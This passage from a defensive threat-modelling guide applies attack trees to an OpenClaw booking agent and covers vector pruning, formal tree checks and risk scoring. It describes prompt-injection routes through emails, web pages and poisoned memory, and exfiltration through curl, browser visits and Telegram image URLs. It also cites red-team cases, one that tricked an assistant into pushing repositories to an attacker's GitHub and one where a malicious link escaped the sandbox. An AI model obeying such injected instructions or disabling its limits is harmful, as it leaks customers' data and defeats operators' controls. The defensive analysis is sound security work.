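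Starting from entry points can also reveal harms missing from the initial list. An analyst who traces the path from the email to the file-writing tool would soon wonder what happens if the agent edits a deployment script, which is the scenario missing from the paper's list of nine.

The method is weaker on accidents. Schneider defines an entry point as a channel through which an attacker could introduce malicious content, and the mistaken cancellation of paid bookings had no such channel. The method is also less sure to cover every harm, because the analyst decides which chains are riskiest before drawing their trees, and a harm that no one thought to trace gets no tree. MATRA's matrix has a cell for every asset and property, so the same omission would at least leave a blank cell.

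The two approaches also produce different trees. In one of Schneider's examples, an attacker steals a developer's credentials through a malicious tool server. The root has four children under an AND node: the developer installs the server, malicious instructions reach the agent, the server has access to the credentials, and the agent can make outbound network calls. The last two are conditions of the system that the attacker relies on. MATRA's confidentiality trees have no separate place for access to the data. This doesn't matter while the booking agent can read the whole database, but a developer considering an account without access to customers' names and addresses would need somewhere to record its effect. Adding a third objective to IS6, reading the records, would solve this, and the number of attacks would stay at 42 if there were only one way to read them.

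Schneider's trees need some corrections before anyone uses them for calculations. Two of the trees in the slides put an optional persistence step under an AND node. Taken literally, this makes the step compulsory, so the tree for a poisoned answer would also require the poison to reach the next user. Persistence should have its own tree, or the root should be an OR node with a one-off attack and a persistent attack as its children.

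For the booking platform, it makes sense to build MATRA's trees first and then trace each entry point through the zones to find missing links. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI (2019) also connects harms to attack paths in its EBIOS Risk Manager method. Its strategic scenarios describe how a risk source could cause a feared event affecting a business asset, sometimes through a partner or supplier. Participants then turn each path into an operational scenario, a chain of elementary actions on the system's components, and assess its likelihood.

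### When to stop refining

Schneider warns that a vague root, such as "attacker compromises the agent", leads to branches that are just as vague three levels down. Schneider instead proposes an "evil user story", a sentence that gives a persona, a goal and an impact. For IS6, it might be "As a malicious customer, I want the support agent to send me other customers' bookings, so that I can sell their details." If nobody can name the persona, Schneider considers the threat more a worry than a threat. Accidents need an exception because no persona wants them.

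At the bottom of the tree, the analyst can stop dividing a vector when all of these are true:

- It names one technique and a specific channel, tool or data store from the data flow diagram.
- The threat source could start it from where it stands, without first completing another attack.
- The analyst can give it one likelihood rating without adding "it depends".
- Each control under consideration affects the whole vector or none of it.

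In CAPEC, MITRE's catalogue of attack patterns, *Domains of Attack* arranges patterns by level of abstraction, from broad "meta" patterns down to "standard" and "detailed" ones. A detailed pattern typically uses a specific technique against a specific technology and, as MITRE notes, often requires its own protection mechanism. MATRA's vectors should be about as specific, but each should cover less of an attack, because a detailed pattern covers a complete attack and a complete attack in a tree takes at least one vector from each objective.

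The workspace file in the IS6 outline fails the second test if the attacker is a customer. Customers can't write to the developer's workspace, so the attacker would first have to manipulate the agent by email into editing the file. The analyst should either add that step beneath the vector or link to a separate tree for workspace tampering.

Schneider's malicious tool server example shows why the test about controls matters. One of its branches is a "rug pull", in which a tool changes after the developer has approved it. The developer can store a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved description and check the current description against it on every use. This catches a changed description, but not a tool that keeps its description and behaves differently. Because the fingerprint stops only one of these attacks, the rug pull should be two vectors.

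*ClawSafety* (2026), an experimental study of attacks on agents, found that each channel posed different problems for the people designing the injections. An email had to look like a natural continuation of the inbox's business, while a web page had to overcome the lower trust that agents give to outside content. The tree should therefore keep email and web pages separate.

The case for dividing workspace files further is less clear. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tested attacks through several of OpenClaw's files, with 30 cases per file. With GPT-5.4, the attack succeeded in 60% of cases through AGENTS.md, which contains standing instructions, but in only 20% through SOUL.md, which describes the agent's character. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, those rates were 87% and 70%, and the lowest rate for any file tested was 47%, through USER.md. A division based on these rates might have to change whenever the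 developer changes models. Dividing the files by who can write to them, or by which ones the developer can make read-only, would last longer.

A tree is probably too generic if its vectors would fit another company's agent without changes, or if two analysts rate the same vector differently because they are imagining different attacks. "Prompt injection" as a vector has both problems, since it could mean anything from a stranger's Telegram message to a sentence in a booking record.

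A tree is too finely divided when neighbouring vectors have the same rating and the same controls work against them. An email can hide instructions in white text or in an HTML comment, but for the booking agent these can usually share one vector. They would need separate vectors if, for example, the email plugin removed comments but kept white text. Unnecessary divisions take time to maintain and can inflate any score that counts all the vectors.

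## Keeping only the vectors the architecture permits in each scenario

The tree for leaked customer records (IS6) has 13 vectors. An analyst building trees for all nine scenarios could copy most of these vectors into every tree, since the same agent, mailbox and tools appear each time. Van hamme and colleagues prevent this by including in each tree only the combinations of vector and scenario that the architecture makes possible. For example, they exclude data exfiltration vectors from integrity trees and include vectors for expensive queries only in the tree for the database's availability (IS5). This rule is meant to keep each tree realistic and to prevent double-counting when someone later adds up the risks.

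The paper does not explain how to decide whether a combination is possible. An analyst can settle most cases with four questions:

1. **Reach.** Can this threat source put something into the entry point?
2. **Flow.** Does a data flow lead from the entry point, through the model, to the tool?
3. **Permission.** Does the tool have the access it needs, such as a database account that can change records?
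4. **Effect.** Would the tool's action cause the harm in this scenario?

A malicious customer emails the support mailbox, hoping to receive other customers' records in the reply. Any customer can write to the mailbox, so the attack passes the reach check. The plugin sends the text through the gateway to the model, which can request a reply through the `message` tool, so a flow exists. The agent's database account can read customer records, and the plugin can send mail. The attacker receives the records, which is the harm in IS6. The same reply fails the effect check for IS8, the corruption of booking records, because sending a record doesn't alter it.

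Each vector is only part of an attack, so the questions apply differently to entry and action vectors. Whether an entry vector belongs in a tree depends mostly on the threat source, while for an action vector it depends mostly on the harm. For example, a support email that can redirect the agent towards a leak can also redirect it towards a heavy query, so it belongs in every tree for an attacker who can write to the mailbox. Accidents have no entry point, so instead of asking about reach, the analyst asks whether ordinary work could lead the model to use this tool in this way.

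An analyst should test who can reach an agent's interfaces instead of assuming it. MITRE describes a researcher who found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces on the public internet in January 2026. The researcher obtained credentials for connected applications from OpenClaw's configuration file, then used the chat interface to run the agent's skills and gain full control of the container. Owners who believed that only they could reach the interface would have removed this vector from their trees.

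General threat lists can't answer the four questions for a particular deployment. OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework*, a threat model for the whole platform, puts nothing explicitly out of scope and covers channels such as WhatsApp, Discord, Signal and Slack. This breadth suits developers who don't know which channels their users will connect. The booking platform uses only Telegram and email, so a Discord vector fails the question about flow. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 198 papers on attacks and defences, is more specific than a general list. It classifies threats by severity and type of deployment, taking account of design choices such as where prompts come from and which resources the system can access. An analyst could use such a classification to shorten the list before examining the actual system.

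### Nine vectors in three trees

The table below applies the questions to the three scenarios the case study analyses in most detail. Each column pairs a scenario with the paper's threat source. "Link" marks a step that can prepare for the harm but doesn't itself cause it.

| Vector | IS5: competitor disrupts bookings | IS6: customer steals records | IS8: accident corrupts records |
|---|---|---|---|
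| Order typed into the Telegram channel | Keep, but score low if pairing is on | Keep, but score low if pairing is on | Remove: no attacker |
| Instructions in a support email | Keep | Keep | Remove: no attacker |
| Model's mistake in a routine task | Move to an accident tree | Move to an accident tree | Keep |
| `exec`: upload with curl | Remove: doesn't disrupt the database | Keep | Remove: changes no record |
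| `message`: reply containing records | Remove: doesn't disrupt the database | Keep | Remove: changes no record |
| `exec`: query joining every booking to every other | Keep | Remove: sends nothing out | Remove: only reads data |
| `exec`: update that omits the payment condition | Keep only if a test shows that it blocks other queries | Remove: sends nothing out | Keep |
| `exec`: deletion of the bookings table | Keep | Remove: sends nothing out | Keep |
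| False note in long-term memory | Link | Link | Link: a wrong note could cause a later mistake |

Most of the removed vectors, including both of the paper's examples, fail on effect. The IS8 column has no attacker only because the paper analyses that scenario as an accident. If the developer also worried about a customer deliberately corrupting bookings, the analyst would draw another tree for IS8, and the support email would be a vector again.

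The "accident tree" entries also matter because an agent can easily generate a heavy query during routine work, though Van hamme and colleagues treat IS5 as mainly a concern about attackers. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a similar accident, reported by Google's security consultancy Mandiant. An accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in under an hour, which also disrupted active business transactions.

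The paper's vectors for IS5 are a join that produces an enormous result, a full table scan, and many simultaneous database sessions. It omits deleting the bookings table, even though the agent has unrestricted SQL access and a short command that deletes the table would stop bookings at least as effectively. The omission probably comes from the scenario's wording, which describes the harm as disruption and adds "heavy queries" in brackets. Writing the method into the root makes other methods look irrelevant. Those methods also need different controls, because a query time limit won't stop a quick deletion. The root should therefore name the harm and leave the methods to the tree.

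The questions remove very few of the 13 vectors in the IS6 tree, since the analyst chose them with a leak in mind. The most doubtful is an instruction hidden in a booking record. It fails the question about reach if customers can't write text that the agent later reads, but even a name field might be long enough for a short instruction. The rule saves more work by keeping these vectors out of trees where they have no effect.

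### Removing a vector or scoring it low

The analyst should remove an attack vector that has no path in the architecture. If a path exists but a control blocks it, the vector should stay in the tree with a low score, because controls fail and configurations change.

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) gives an example of a threat with no path. An organisation's leaders asked their security team to protect against model theft and poisoned training data. But the application sent its requests to an outside company's model, so the organisation's environment had no model to steal and no training data to poison. The booking developer is in the same position, because Claude runs on Anthropic's computers. An analyst can remove "steal the model's weights from the workstation" from the attack tree and spend the time on something else.

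An upload with curl from a sandbox without a network connection is different, because only the sandbox's network setting stops it. The agent still has a shell, curl may still be installed, and the records are still within reach. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* documents an "elevated" mode that lets shell commands run outside the ordinary sandbox, although it can't override a sandbox that a user's role requires. If the developer turns this mode on to fix an urgent problem, the upload may work again. Giving the vector a low score keeps it visible, so the developer can check what a changed setting would expose.

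Attackers can also change settings themselves. In another case MITRE investigated, a researcher built a malicious link that took over an OpenClaw installation after one click. The attack connected to the victim's local gateway, modified the agent's configuration, and escaped the sandbox. An attacker could then switch off user confirmation and run commands on the host computer. If an analyst had removed every vector the sandbox blocks, the attack tree would be missing the attacks that this one makes possible.

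The same reasoning applies to a list of approved commands. OpenClaw's *Execution (AML.TA0005)* still rates the risk of bypassing such a list as High, even though the software now checks commands for several kinds of disguise. A model's resistance to prompt injection is also a control. According to OpenClaw, attackers in a 2026 crowdsourced test succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting attacks in which the model both carried out the instruction and concealed it. Yet attackers who adapt to the best defences still succeed more than 80% of the time. An injection vector should therefore stay in the tree however well the model performs on a standard test.

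Van hamme and colleagues are inconsistent about this for IS8. In their main text, they treat a read-only database account as eliminating the action objective, but in the full tree they keep the objective and reduce its likelihood to Low. Keeping it is better. The password file in the workspace may hold the login for an account that can write, since the booking site has to save bookings. If the developer gives the agent a read-only account but leaves the old password in the file, the agent could still read the password and log in with it. Removing the objective would leave IS8's AND node with an impossible child, so the whole scenario would disappear and nobody would have a reason to check the file.

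When it is unclear whether to keep a vector, the analyst can consider what would have to change for the attack to work. If someone would have to install or build something new, the analyst can remove the vector and note what change would require adding it back. The vector should stay if a changed setting, a mistake or a software bug would be enough. For example, a command from a stranger on Telegram stays in the tree with a low score while pairing is on, because the developer could approve the wrong person or relax the pairing rule. The analyst could remove it if the developer had never connected Telegram. Vectors that use a browser tool also stay if the developer has only disabled the tool in the settings.

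The analyst needs the settings in force, which may differ from those in the deployment's documents. In OpenClaw, `openclaw sandbox explain` shows how the agent's commands actually run, and `openclaw security audit` reports settings that have drifted from the intended configuration.

A control may also block only some of the routes to a tool. Suppose OpenClaw sandboxes every session except the main one, and the email plugin handles customers' mail in a separate session whose sandbox has no network connection. A support email then can't trigger an upload with curl, but a web page can if the developer asks the agent to read it in the main session. One score for "upload with curl" would be wrong for one of these attacks. The analyst should divide the tree by session above the AND node. If only the vector were split, that node would still combine the support email with the upload from the main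 session.

### Checking the tree against the system

The four questions are an informal version of a problem that researchers have defined mathematically. *Is my attack tree correct?* (Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy, 2017) sets out conditions for judging whether a tree fits the system it describes. It represents the system as a finite set of states and the possible moves between them. For the booking agent, a state could record whether the sandbox is on, whether the model is following injected instructions, and who has the customer records.

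Each node in the tree has a goal with a starting condition and an end condition. A path is a sequence of states, and it achieves the goal if the starting condition is true in its first state and the end condition is true in its last. In IS6, the path might begin with the records only in the database and end with a copy on the attacker's computer. Giving both conditions is more precise than using a label such as "steal records", which leaves out where the attacker starts.

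Let G be the set of all paths that achieve a node's goal, and let R be the set of all paths that its children describe together. For an OR node, R contains every path that achieves any child's goal. For a SAND node, R contains the paths made by joining the children's paths end to end, in order. For an AND node, the children's paths may overlap, but together they must cover the whole path. Audinot and colleagues then define five properties:

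| Property | Condition | Example from the IS6 tree |
|---|---|---|
| Admissibility | G and R each contain at least one path, and the same holds for every node below | A leaf for stealing Claude's weights from the workstation fails, because no path leads there |
| Meet | G and R have at least one path in common | The tree passes if an injected email followed by a reply really delivers the records |
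| Under-Match | Every path in R is also in G | The tree fails if it counts a posted Telegram link as a leak before anything has opened the link |
| Over-Match | Every path in G is also in R | The tree fails if records can leave in a reply and the tree omits replies |
| Match | G and R are the same set | The tree passes only if it has no false attacks and no missing ones |

A leaf has no children, so the only requirement is that its G isn't empty. Meet, Under-Match, Over-Match and Match apply to admissible trees with at least one level of children, and the analyst checks them at each node. In such a tree, Under-Match and Over-Match each guarantee Meet but not each other, and Match requires both.

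In the Telegram example, if "move the records out" means that the attacker's server has received them, posting a link isn't enough. The analyst can correct the tree by making the link vector end when the server receives the data. Without this correction, Under-Match would fail because R would contain a path that stops at an unopened link.

Audinot and colleagues use the example of a building to show how an attack tree can miss an attack. An intruder wants to reach a safe in a locked room without appearing on camera. The tree covers entry through a window and through two doors. They then add a roof window and write the tree's two branches so that both assume it is closed. All the attacks in the tree work, so its root has Under-Match. But the tree omits entry through the roof window when it is open, so the root does not have Over-Match.

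The wall window in the same example helps explain the difference between removing a vector and scoring it low. The researchers leave the window's initial position unspecified because an analyst may not know or be able to predict whether it will be open during an attack. An analyst can treat the sandbox the same way. If the model of the booking system fixes the sandbox as on and allows no way around it, the curl upload has no path and fails admissibility. If the sandbox may be on or off, the path exists and the vector stays. The analyst has to decide which controls might change, because the mathematics doesn't determine which of these models to use.

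### Why a defender needs Over-Match

Under-Match is enough for someone looking for a vulnerability, because every attack on such a tree is real and they need only one that works. A defender needs Over-Match to know that blocking everything on the tree would prevent the harm. Over-Match means that every path in G is also in R, so blocking all of R blocks all of G. If even one path in G is missing from R, the defender could block the entire tree and still lose the customer records.

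Pruning can break this guarantee. Deleting a vector from an OR node removes paths from R. Over-Match still holds if those paths never led to the harm, or if another vector also covers them. It fails if any of them can lead to the harm and no other vector covers it. Suppose an analyst deletes "reply to the customer's email" from the IS6 tree because replying to customers is normal behaviour. This removes six of the tree's 42 attacks, one for each way to manipulate the model. The developer could then close all six remaining exits, and the agent could still leak records in a reply.

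Adding an unnecessary vector to an OR node does less harm. It can't break Over-Match, because R only grows, but it may break Under-Match or admissibility. Audinot and colleagues point out that irrelevant branches lengthen the analysis, and extra vectors can also inflate a total across scenarios. When the evidence is unclear, a defender should usually keep the vector and mark it as uncertain.

The root can also violate Over-Match. If IS6's goal is only that customer records leak, then G includes accidental leaks and theft by a malicious plugin, neither of which requires manipulating the model. The analyst should name the threat source in the root or add branches for accidents and plugins.

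Audinot and colleagues recommend checking admissibility and Meet first, because a tree that fails these checks isn't yet worth analysing. Trees that experts draw from example attacks usually have Meet. The defender then checks Over-Match. Full Match is often too much to expect from a tree drawn by hand, because the analyst rarely knows everything about the system.

### Which checks are computationally hard

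For OR and SAND nodes, all five properties can be checked in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate as the system gets larger. For AND nodes, checking admissibility or Meet is NP-complete and checking Under-Match is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case for any of these three. For Over-Match and Match at AND nodes, Audinot and colleagues prove only that the problem belongs to co-NP, which limits how hard it can be but doesn't rule out a fast method.

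The difficulty comes from the many ways in which an AND node's children can overlap. The proof for admissibility uses the Boolean satisfiability problem, in which one must choose "true" or "false" for each variable so that every condition in a list holds. A typical condition is "p is true or q is false". The researchers build a system in which a path sets one variable at each step, and an AND node in which each child represents one condition. The node has a path exactly when the logic problem has a solution, so a fast way to check every AND node would also be a fast way to solve every such problem.

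This is less of a problem for MATRA's trees because their AND nodes have only two children, which can overlap in only a few ways. In IS6, the manipulation comes before the leak, so the analyst may be able to replace the AND node with a SAND node. That makes the check easier but excludes any attack in which the steps happen in another order, so the analyst should make the change only if the system forces that order.

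A single counterexample, a path that causes the harm but isn't on the tree, is enough to settle Over-Match. Confirming such a path is quick, although finding it may not be. A security tester who leaks records by an unlisted route has found one without using a mathematical model.

Building the model is probably the larger obstacle, because the result covers only the states and moves that the analyst included, and a data flow can be missing. In one of Mandiant's tests, the testers entered a malicious script into a customer's chatbot, which handled it safely in normal replies. They then asked the chatbot to summarise the application's log. This loaded the original script into a browser running in the background, which gave the testers access to other cloud resources. A model without the flow from the log to that browser could have passed an Over-Match check and still missed the attack.

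### One tool that causes several harms

The paper's rule about integrity trees is easy to misread as a rule about tools. MITRE lists shell commands, file access, email and messaging both as ways to move data out and as ways to destroy it. An analyst who sorted whole tools into confidentiality and integrity would therefore lose real attacks. The `message` tool can do at least three kinds of damage in the booking deployment, and each needs its own vector:

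- A reply containing other customers' records belongs in IS6.
- A false cancellation notice belongs in IS2, the scenario for unauthorised messages.
- A message asking customers for their passwords belongs in IS9, the phishing scenario.

The same distinction applies to curl. Uploading records with it belongs in IS6, but curl can also send a cancellation request to the booking site, if the site accepts such requests from other programs. That vector would belong in IS8.

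Some actions cause two harms. An email that sends stolen records to a malicious customer is also an unauthorised message to a customer, so it fits both IS6 and IS2. The email would stay out of IS2 under the paper's first example, because it moves data out, but it belongs there under the effect question. The developer could narrow IS2 to false or misleading messages, which would leave the email only in the IS6 tree. Otherwise the analyst should keep it in both trees and mark it as shared, to avoid counting it twice in a later total.

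According to OpenClaw, an agent with access to the `message` tool can send messages to other conversations and through other channel providers. An instruction that arrives by email may therefore lead the agent to send a Telegram message, so an analyst shouldn't remove a combination of vector and scenario just because the attack enters and exits through different channels.

### Steps that prepare a later attack

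A false note in long-term memory doesn't send any records out, so it fails on effect for IS6. But removing the memory vector would also remove the delayed leak, in which the agent acts on the note in a later task. This is why the table has a separate "link" decision. The analyst adds the preparation to the tree as a sequence:

```
Customer records leak through a false memory (SAND)
    1. A support email manipulates the model
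    2. The agent saves a false note in long-term memory
    3. A later task causes the agent to read the note
    4. The email tool sends the records to the attacker
```

In one Mandiant assessment, the testers used a flaw in access permissions to store a malicious prompt in another person's user profile. The agent then emailed private data to the testers every time that person logged in. OpenClaw's memory could allow a similar attack. MITRE found that the memory stored text from web pages, users' commands and the output of third-party skills in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry dates. A note from a malicious email could therefore look much like a note from the developer.

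These sequences are difficult to find on a data flow diagram, which shows where data can go but not what happened earlier. *On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects* (2022) makes the same point about attack trees in general, noting that sequential attacks are difficult to find by observing a system's static structure. For each data store that the agent can write to, including the workspace files, the analyst should note which later tasks read the data.

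The analyst should treat weakened security settings (IS7) similarly. A sandboxed upload may deserve a low score alone, but an attacker who can first turn off the sandbox has a better chance. The analyst should add that sequence as its own branch and give the upload step the score it would have without the sandbox. OpenClaw recommends denying four tools, including `gateway`, to any agent that handles untrusted content. The booking agent reads strangers' email, so the developer should follow this advice. Once the tools are denied, the branch stays in the tree with a lower score.

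Stolen credentials are the clearest exception to the paper's rule that vectors for moving data out don't belong in integrity trees. Suppose an injected instruction makes the agent send an attacker the production database password. If the database accepts outside connections, the attacker can log in and change bookings without using the agent again. Under the paper's rule, the theft would fall under IS1 or IS3, but here it is also a step towards corrupting records. Giving the agent a read-only account wouldn't prevent this if the stolen password belonged to an account with write access. An IS8 tree for an attacker therefore needs a sequence that starts with the theft and ends with the database change.

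### Approved destinations

A list of approved websites can make a vector look impossible when it isn't, as with EchoLeak. Help Net Security describes a 2026 Mandiant test of an internal AI assistant that managed a company's code repositories and its build and release systems. The testers persuaded the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled. Because GitHub was an approved domain, the assistant could push copies of sensitive internal repositories to the testers' account.

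The company's domain list controlled which services the assistant could contact, but not which accounts it could reach on them. Anybody can open a GitHub account, so an approved service could still lead to an attacker, and the company's block on uploads to unknown websites is not a reason to remove this vector. The vector passes on reach, flow and permission, and its effect is a leak. For the booking developer, "push the source code to an outside GitHub account" would belong in IS3, and "push a file of customer records" would belong in IS6.

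The email controls for IS6 have a similar weakness. Van hamme and colleagues propose a list of approved recipients, but a list that includes all customers would also approve a malicious customer.

For any approved destination, the analyst should find out who can create an account there and whose credentials the agent can use. The booking developer could restrict the agent to particular repositories and reject access tokens that arrive in messages. For email, ordinary software could check that a reply contains only the recipient's bookings. These controls would make the leaks less likely, but the vectors should remain in the trees because a new repository or a change to the email software could reopen the attack path.

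## Scoring a scenario and testing controls on the tree

After deciding which vectors belong in a tree, the analyst rates how likely each one is to succeed and combines the ratings into a risk score for the scenario. MATRA uses three grades (Low, Moderate and High) and three lookup tables. To test a control, the analyst changes the ratings it affects, looks up the results again and checks whether the score changes.

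### From a vector to a risk score

The first table compares the attacker's capability with the skill a vector requires. Van hamme and colleagues call the result capability fit.

| Attacker's capability | Low skill required | Moderate skill required | High skill required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Moderate | Low |
| Moderate | High | High | Moderate |
| High | High | High | High |

The malicious customer has Low capability. If hiding a workable instruction in a support email takes Moderate skill, this vector's capability fit is Moderate.

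The analyst then rates the residual success likelihood, the chance that the vector works given the controls already in place. The second table combines the two grades into the vector's likelihood.

| Capability fit | Low residual likelihood | Moderate residual likelihood | High residual likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

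If nothing stops the injected email, its residual success likelihood is High. With Moderate fit, the vector's likelihood comes out as High.

An attacker can choose the easiest vector, so each objective takes the highest likelihood among its vectors. The harm requires every objective, so the scenario takes the lowest likelihood among its objectives. For the leak of customer records (IS6), the calculation is:

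```
scenario likelihood = min( max(vectors that manipulate the model),
                           max(vectors that move the records out) )
```

The analyst could instead rate each of the 42 attacks in that tree by its less likely step and use the rating of the most likely attack. This gives the same answer if every way in can be combined with every way out, so rating the 13 vectors is enough. The rule doesn't account for the number of easy vectors, which is a problem when adding up risks.

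The third table combines the scenario's likelihood with its impact.

| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Very Low (1) | Low (2) | Moderate (3) |
| Moderate | Low (2) | Moderate (4) | High (6) |
| High | Moderate (3) | High (6) | Very High (9) |

Each score is the likelihood grade multiplied by the impact grade, with the grades counted as 1, 2 and 3. Eight of the nine OpenClaw scenarios have High impact, so their scores of 3, 6 or 9 depend only on likelihood. For these scenarios, a control that makes the harm almost impossible gives the same score, 3, as one that makes it fairly unlikely. The scores also only rank the scenarios, so one that scores 9 doesn't necessarily cost the business three times as much, on average, as one that scores 3.

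### The rule for accidents

Accidents have no attacker, so capability fit does not apply to them. The analyst instead rates how likely the mistake is in ordinary work, called its inherent likelihood, and the result can't be higher than this rating.

In the case study, hallucination has a Moderate inherent likelihood, and its residual success likelihood is High because no control reduces it. The second table would combine these grades into High, but under the accident rule the result stays Moderate. This makes sense because a missing control doesn't cause the model to make more mistakes. Taking the lower of the two grades reproduces both of the paper's scores for accidental corruption of booking records (IS8).

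### Scores before and after controls

Van hamme and colleagues work through three scenarios in detail. In the table below, the first objective is to manipulate the model. For the accident scenario, it is instead that the model makes a mistake. The second objective is the action that does the damage.

| Scenario and source | Controls | First objective | Second objective | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
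| IS6, customer | None | High | High | High | 9 |
| IS6, customer | Sandbox | High | High | High | 9 |
| IS6, customer | Approved email recipients and output sanitisation | High | Low | High | 3 |
| IS5, competitor | None | High | High | High | 9 |
| IS5, competitor | Query limits | High | Low | High | 3 |
| IS8, accident | None | Moderate | High | High | 6 |
| IS8, accident | Read-only database account | Moderate | Low | High | 3 |

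Every control that lowers a score does so through the second objective. The support email can still redirect the model, and the model can still leave a condition out of a database command, but the action that follows does less damage.

### Stopping the records from leaving (IS6)

A sandbox without internet access blocks uploads from the shell, but the score stays at 9 because the `message` tool and the browser run outside the sandbox, and Telegram still fetches images from the URLs the agent sends. An objective takes the grade of its easiest vector, so blocking some vectors doesn't change the score while another easy one remains.

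The next two controls apply to email and Telegram. A list of recipients approved by the developer stops the agent from emailing any other address. Output sanitisation uses ordinary software to remove images and links from the agent's messages before they reach Telegram, so the records can't leave inside a URL.

The paper's score of 3 holds only if the tree has no other exits. The table below gives plausible residual likelihoods for the seven exits in the larger IS6 tree, assuming that the sandbox stays on, that its only outside connection is to the database, and that the recipient list includes existing customers.

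| Exit | No controls | Sandbox | Sandbox, recipient list and output sanitisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `exec`: upload with curl | High | Low | Low |
| `exec`: DNS lookup | High | Low | Low |
| `browser`: visit to a URL | High | High | High |
| `message`: reply to the customer | High | High | High |
| `message`: email to a new address | High | High | Low |
| Telegram image | High | High | Low |
| Telegram link | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

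Two exits remain at High, so this larger tree still scores 9. Van hamme and colleagues note that browser exfiltration remains possible with the sandbox in place. Neither an email list nor cleaner Telegram messages would stop the browser from visiting an attacker's URL, and moving the browser into its own container wouldn't help if it could still reach the web. The reply exit also remains open because the attacker is a customer on the email list.

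The developer could close these exits too by removing the browser from any session that reads customer records and adding the software check that looks for other customers' bookings in replies. The sandbox has to stay on, because without it the curl upload would bring the objective back to High.

The controls take away some of the agent's usefulness:

- The sandbox stops shell commands from downloading software or calling outside services.
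- With the recipient list, a new customer's first question waits until the developer approves the address.
- Output sanitisation removes harmless links too, such as a link to a failed payment that the developer wants to inspect.
- A session without a browser can't look up an error message while investigating a customer's account.
- A check on replies may hold back a legitimate one, for example when an office manager asks about a colleague's booking.

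### Limiting expensive queries (IS5)

In the availability scenario, a competitor puts an instruction on a web page that the developer later asks the agent to research. The agent runs a query that pairs every booking with every other booking. With 100,000 bookings the result has 10 billion rows, and computing it uses up the processor time and connections that the booking site needs.

The paper proposes three limits. A time limit stops any query that runs too long. A resource check uses PostgreSQL's `EXPLAIN` command to estimate the resources a query will need, and rejects it if the estimate is too high. A connection limit prevents the agent from opening many sessions at once. All three restrict resource use but don't prevent the injection. A sandbox would not help here, because the agent needs the database connection for its ordinary work.

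Whether these limits deserve a Low rating depends partly on how they are enforced. A PostgreSQL session can change its own `statement_timeout`, the setting the paper suggests for the time limit, so an injected instruction could make the agent switch the limit off first. A separate program that ends long queries would be harder to bypass. The agent also calls the database directly from the shell, so a cost check works only if the developer makes every query pass through it.

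The paper suggests the connection setting `max_connections`, but it applies to the whole server, so the agent's sessions could still use all the connections the web application needs. A separate database account for the agent, with its own connection limit, would solve this.

The limits also stop some legitimate work. A revenue report covering several years may be slow for good reasons, and the developer would have to run it outside the agent or on a copy of the database.

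If the analyst adds deletion of the bookings table to the IS5 tree, the score returns to 9, because it is quick and cheap and needs only one connection. A read-only account would block the deletion, so the developer might choose one for IS5 as well as IS8.

### Preventing wrong changes (IS8)

In the accident scenario, the developer asks the agent to cancel old unpaid bookings, and the agent cancels paid ones too. If the agent has a read-only account, the database rejects the command. The agent is no less likely to make the mistake, but the second objective's rating falls from High to Low, and the score falls from 6 to 3.

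The account also blocks the correct version of the command. The agent can no longer make the cancellations the developer asked for, so the developer has to run the command personally or write a script for this one task.

Van hamme and colleagues also suggest transaction review, which keeps more of the function. The database carries out the change provisionally and makes it permanent only after a person confirms it. The review could catch the mistake if the developer sees that the command would cancel 900 bookings when only 40 were unpaid. It helps less if the developer sees only a plausible line of SQL and approves it out of habit. If the analyst gives this control a Moderate residual likelihood, IS8 stays at 6, because the hallucination objective was already Moderate.

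These scores also depend on the High impact rating for deliberate corruption. With the owner's Moderate rating for accidents, IS8 scores 4 before the control and 2 after it.

### Why a blocked vector can still score Moderate

The scores of 3 for IS5 and IS6 also need checking against the second table. When capability fit is High and residual likelihood is Low, the table gives Moderate. A control can therefore work almost perfectly and still fail to bring a vector down to Low. Whether it can depends on the attacker and on the skill the vector takes:

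| Attacker's capability | Skill a blocked vector must require to score Low |
|---|---|
| Low | Moderate or High |
| Moderate | High |
| High | None is enough |

The competitor in IS5 has Moderate capability, so the paper's score of 3 is correct only if all three expensive queries require High skill. That is hard to defend, because beginners often pair every row with every other row by mistake, and a full table scan is easier still. If any of the three requires Low or Moderate skill, the resource objective stays at Moderate and the score falls only to 6.

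IS6 is easier to defend because the customer has Low capability, so the exits only need to require Moderate skill. Encoding records in an image URL probably requires that much. Asking the agent to put the records in its reply might take only Low skill, in which case IS6 also stops at 6.

An attacker with High capability always has a High fit, so no control can bring any vector below Moderate. A High-impact scenario would score at least 6 however good the defences were. This could tempt an analyst to delete a blocked vector just to lower the score.

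This happens because the table grades a vector higher than one of its two inputs in four of its nine cells. If the inputs were probabilities of two things that must both happen, the result could never exceed the smaller one. Capability fit is not a probability, so the table doesn't have to follow that rule strictly. But residual success likelihood is the chance that the attack works with the controls in place, and it is odd for the overall likelihood to be higher than that.

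FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* makes a similar objection to NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which MATRA adapts. It criticises the guide's overall likelihood scale because a likelihood grade can mean different things in different tables. The institute asks how a practitioner is supposed to explain a separate scale to management, if NIST intended one. A developer who reads "Moderate" next to a blocked attack in MATRA could also ask how to explain that grade.

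A small fix is to cap each vector's score at its residual success likelihood. This changes only two cells, both in the row for High fit. A Moderate residual likelihood would give Moderate instead of High, and a Low one would give Low instead of Moderate. IS5 would then fall to 3 without anyone having to argue that a simple query takes great skill. IS6 would also fall to 3 once every exit was closed.

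A skilled attacker may find a way around a control that stops everyone else. In that case, the analyst should give the control a worse residual rating for that attacker and note the suspected way around it.

### How often injections succeed against 2026 models

The case study rates the residual likelihood of the injection vectors in IS5 as High because it finds no control that applies to them. Laboratories now measure how often injections succeed, so an analyst can compare this rating with their measurements.

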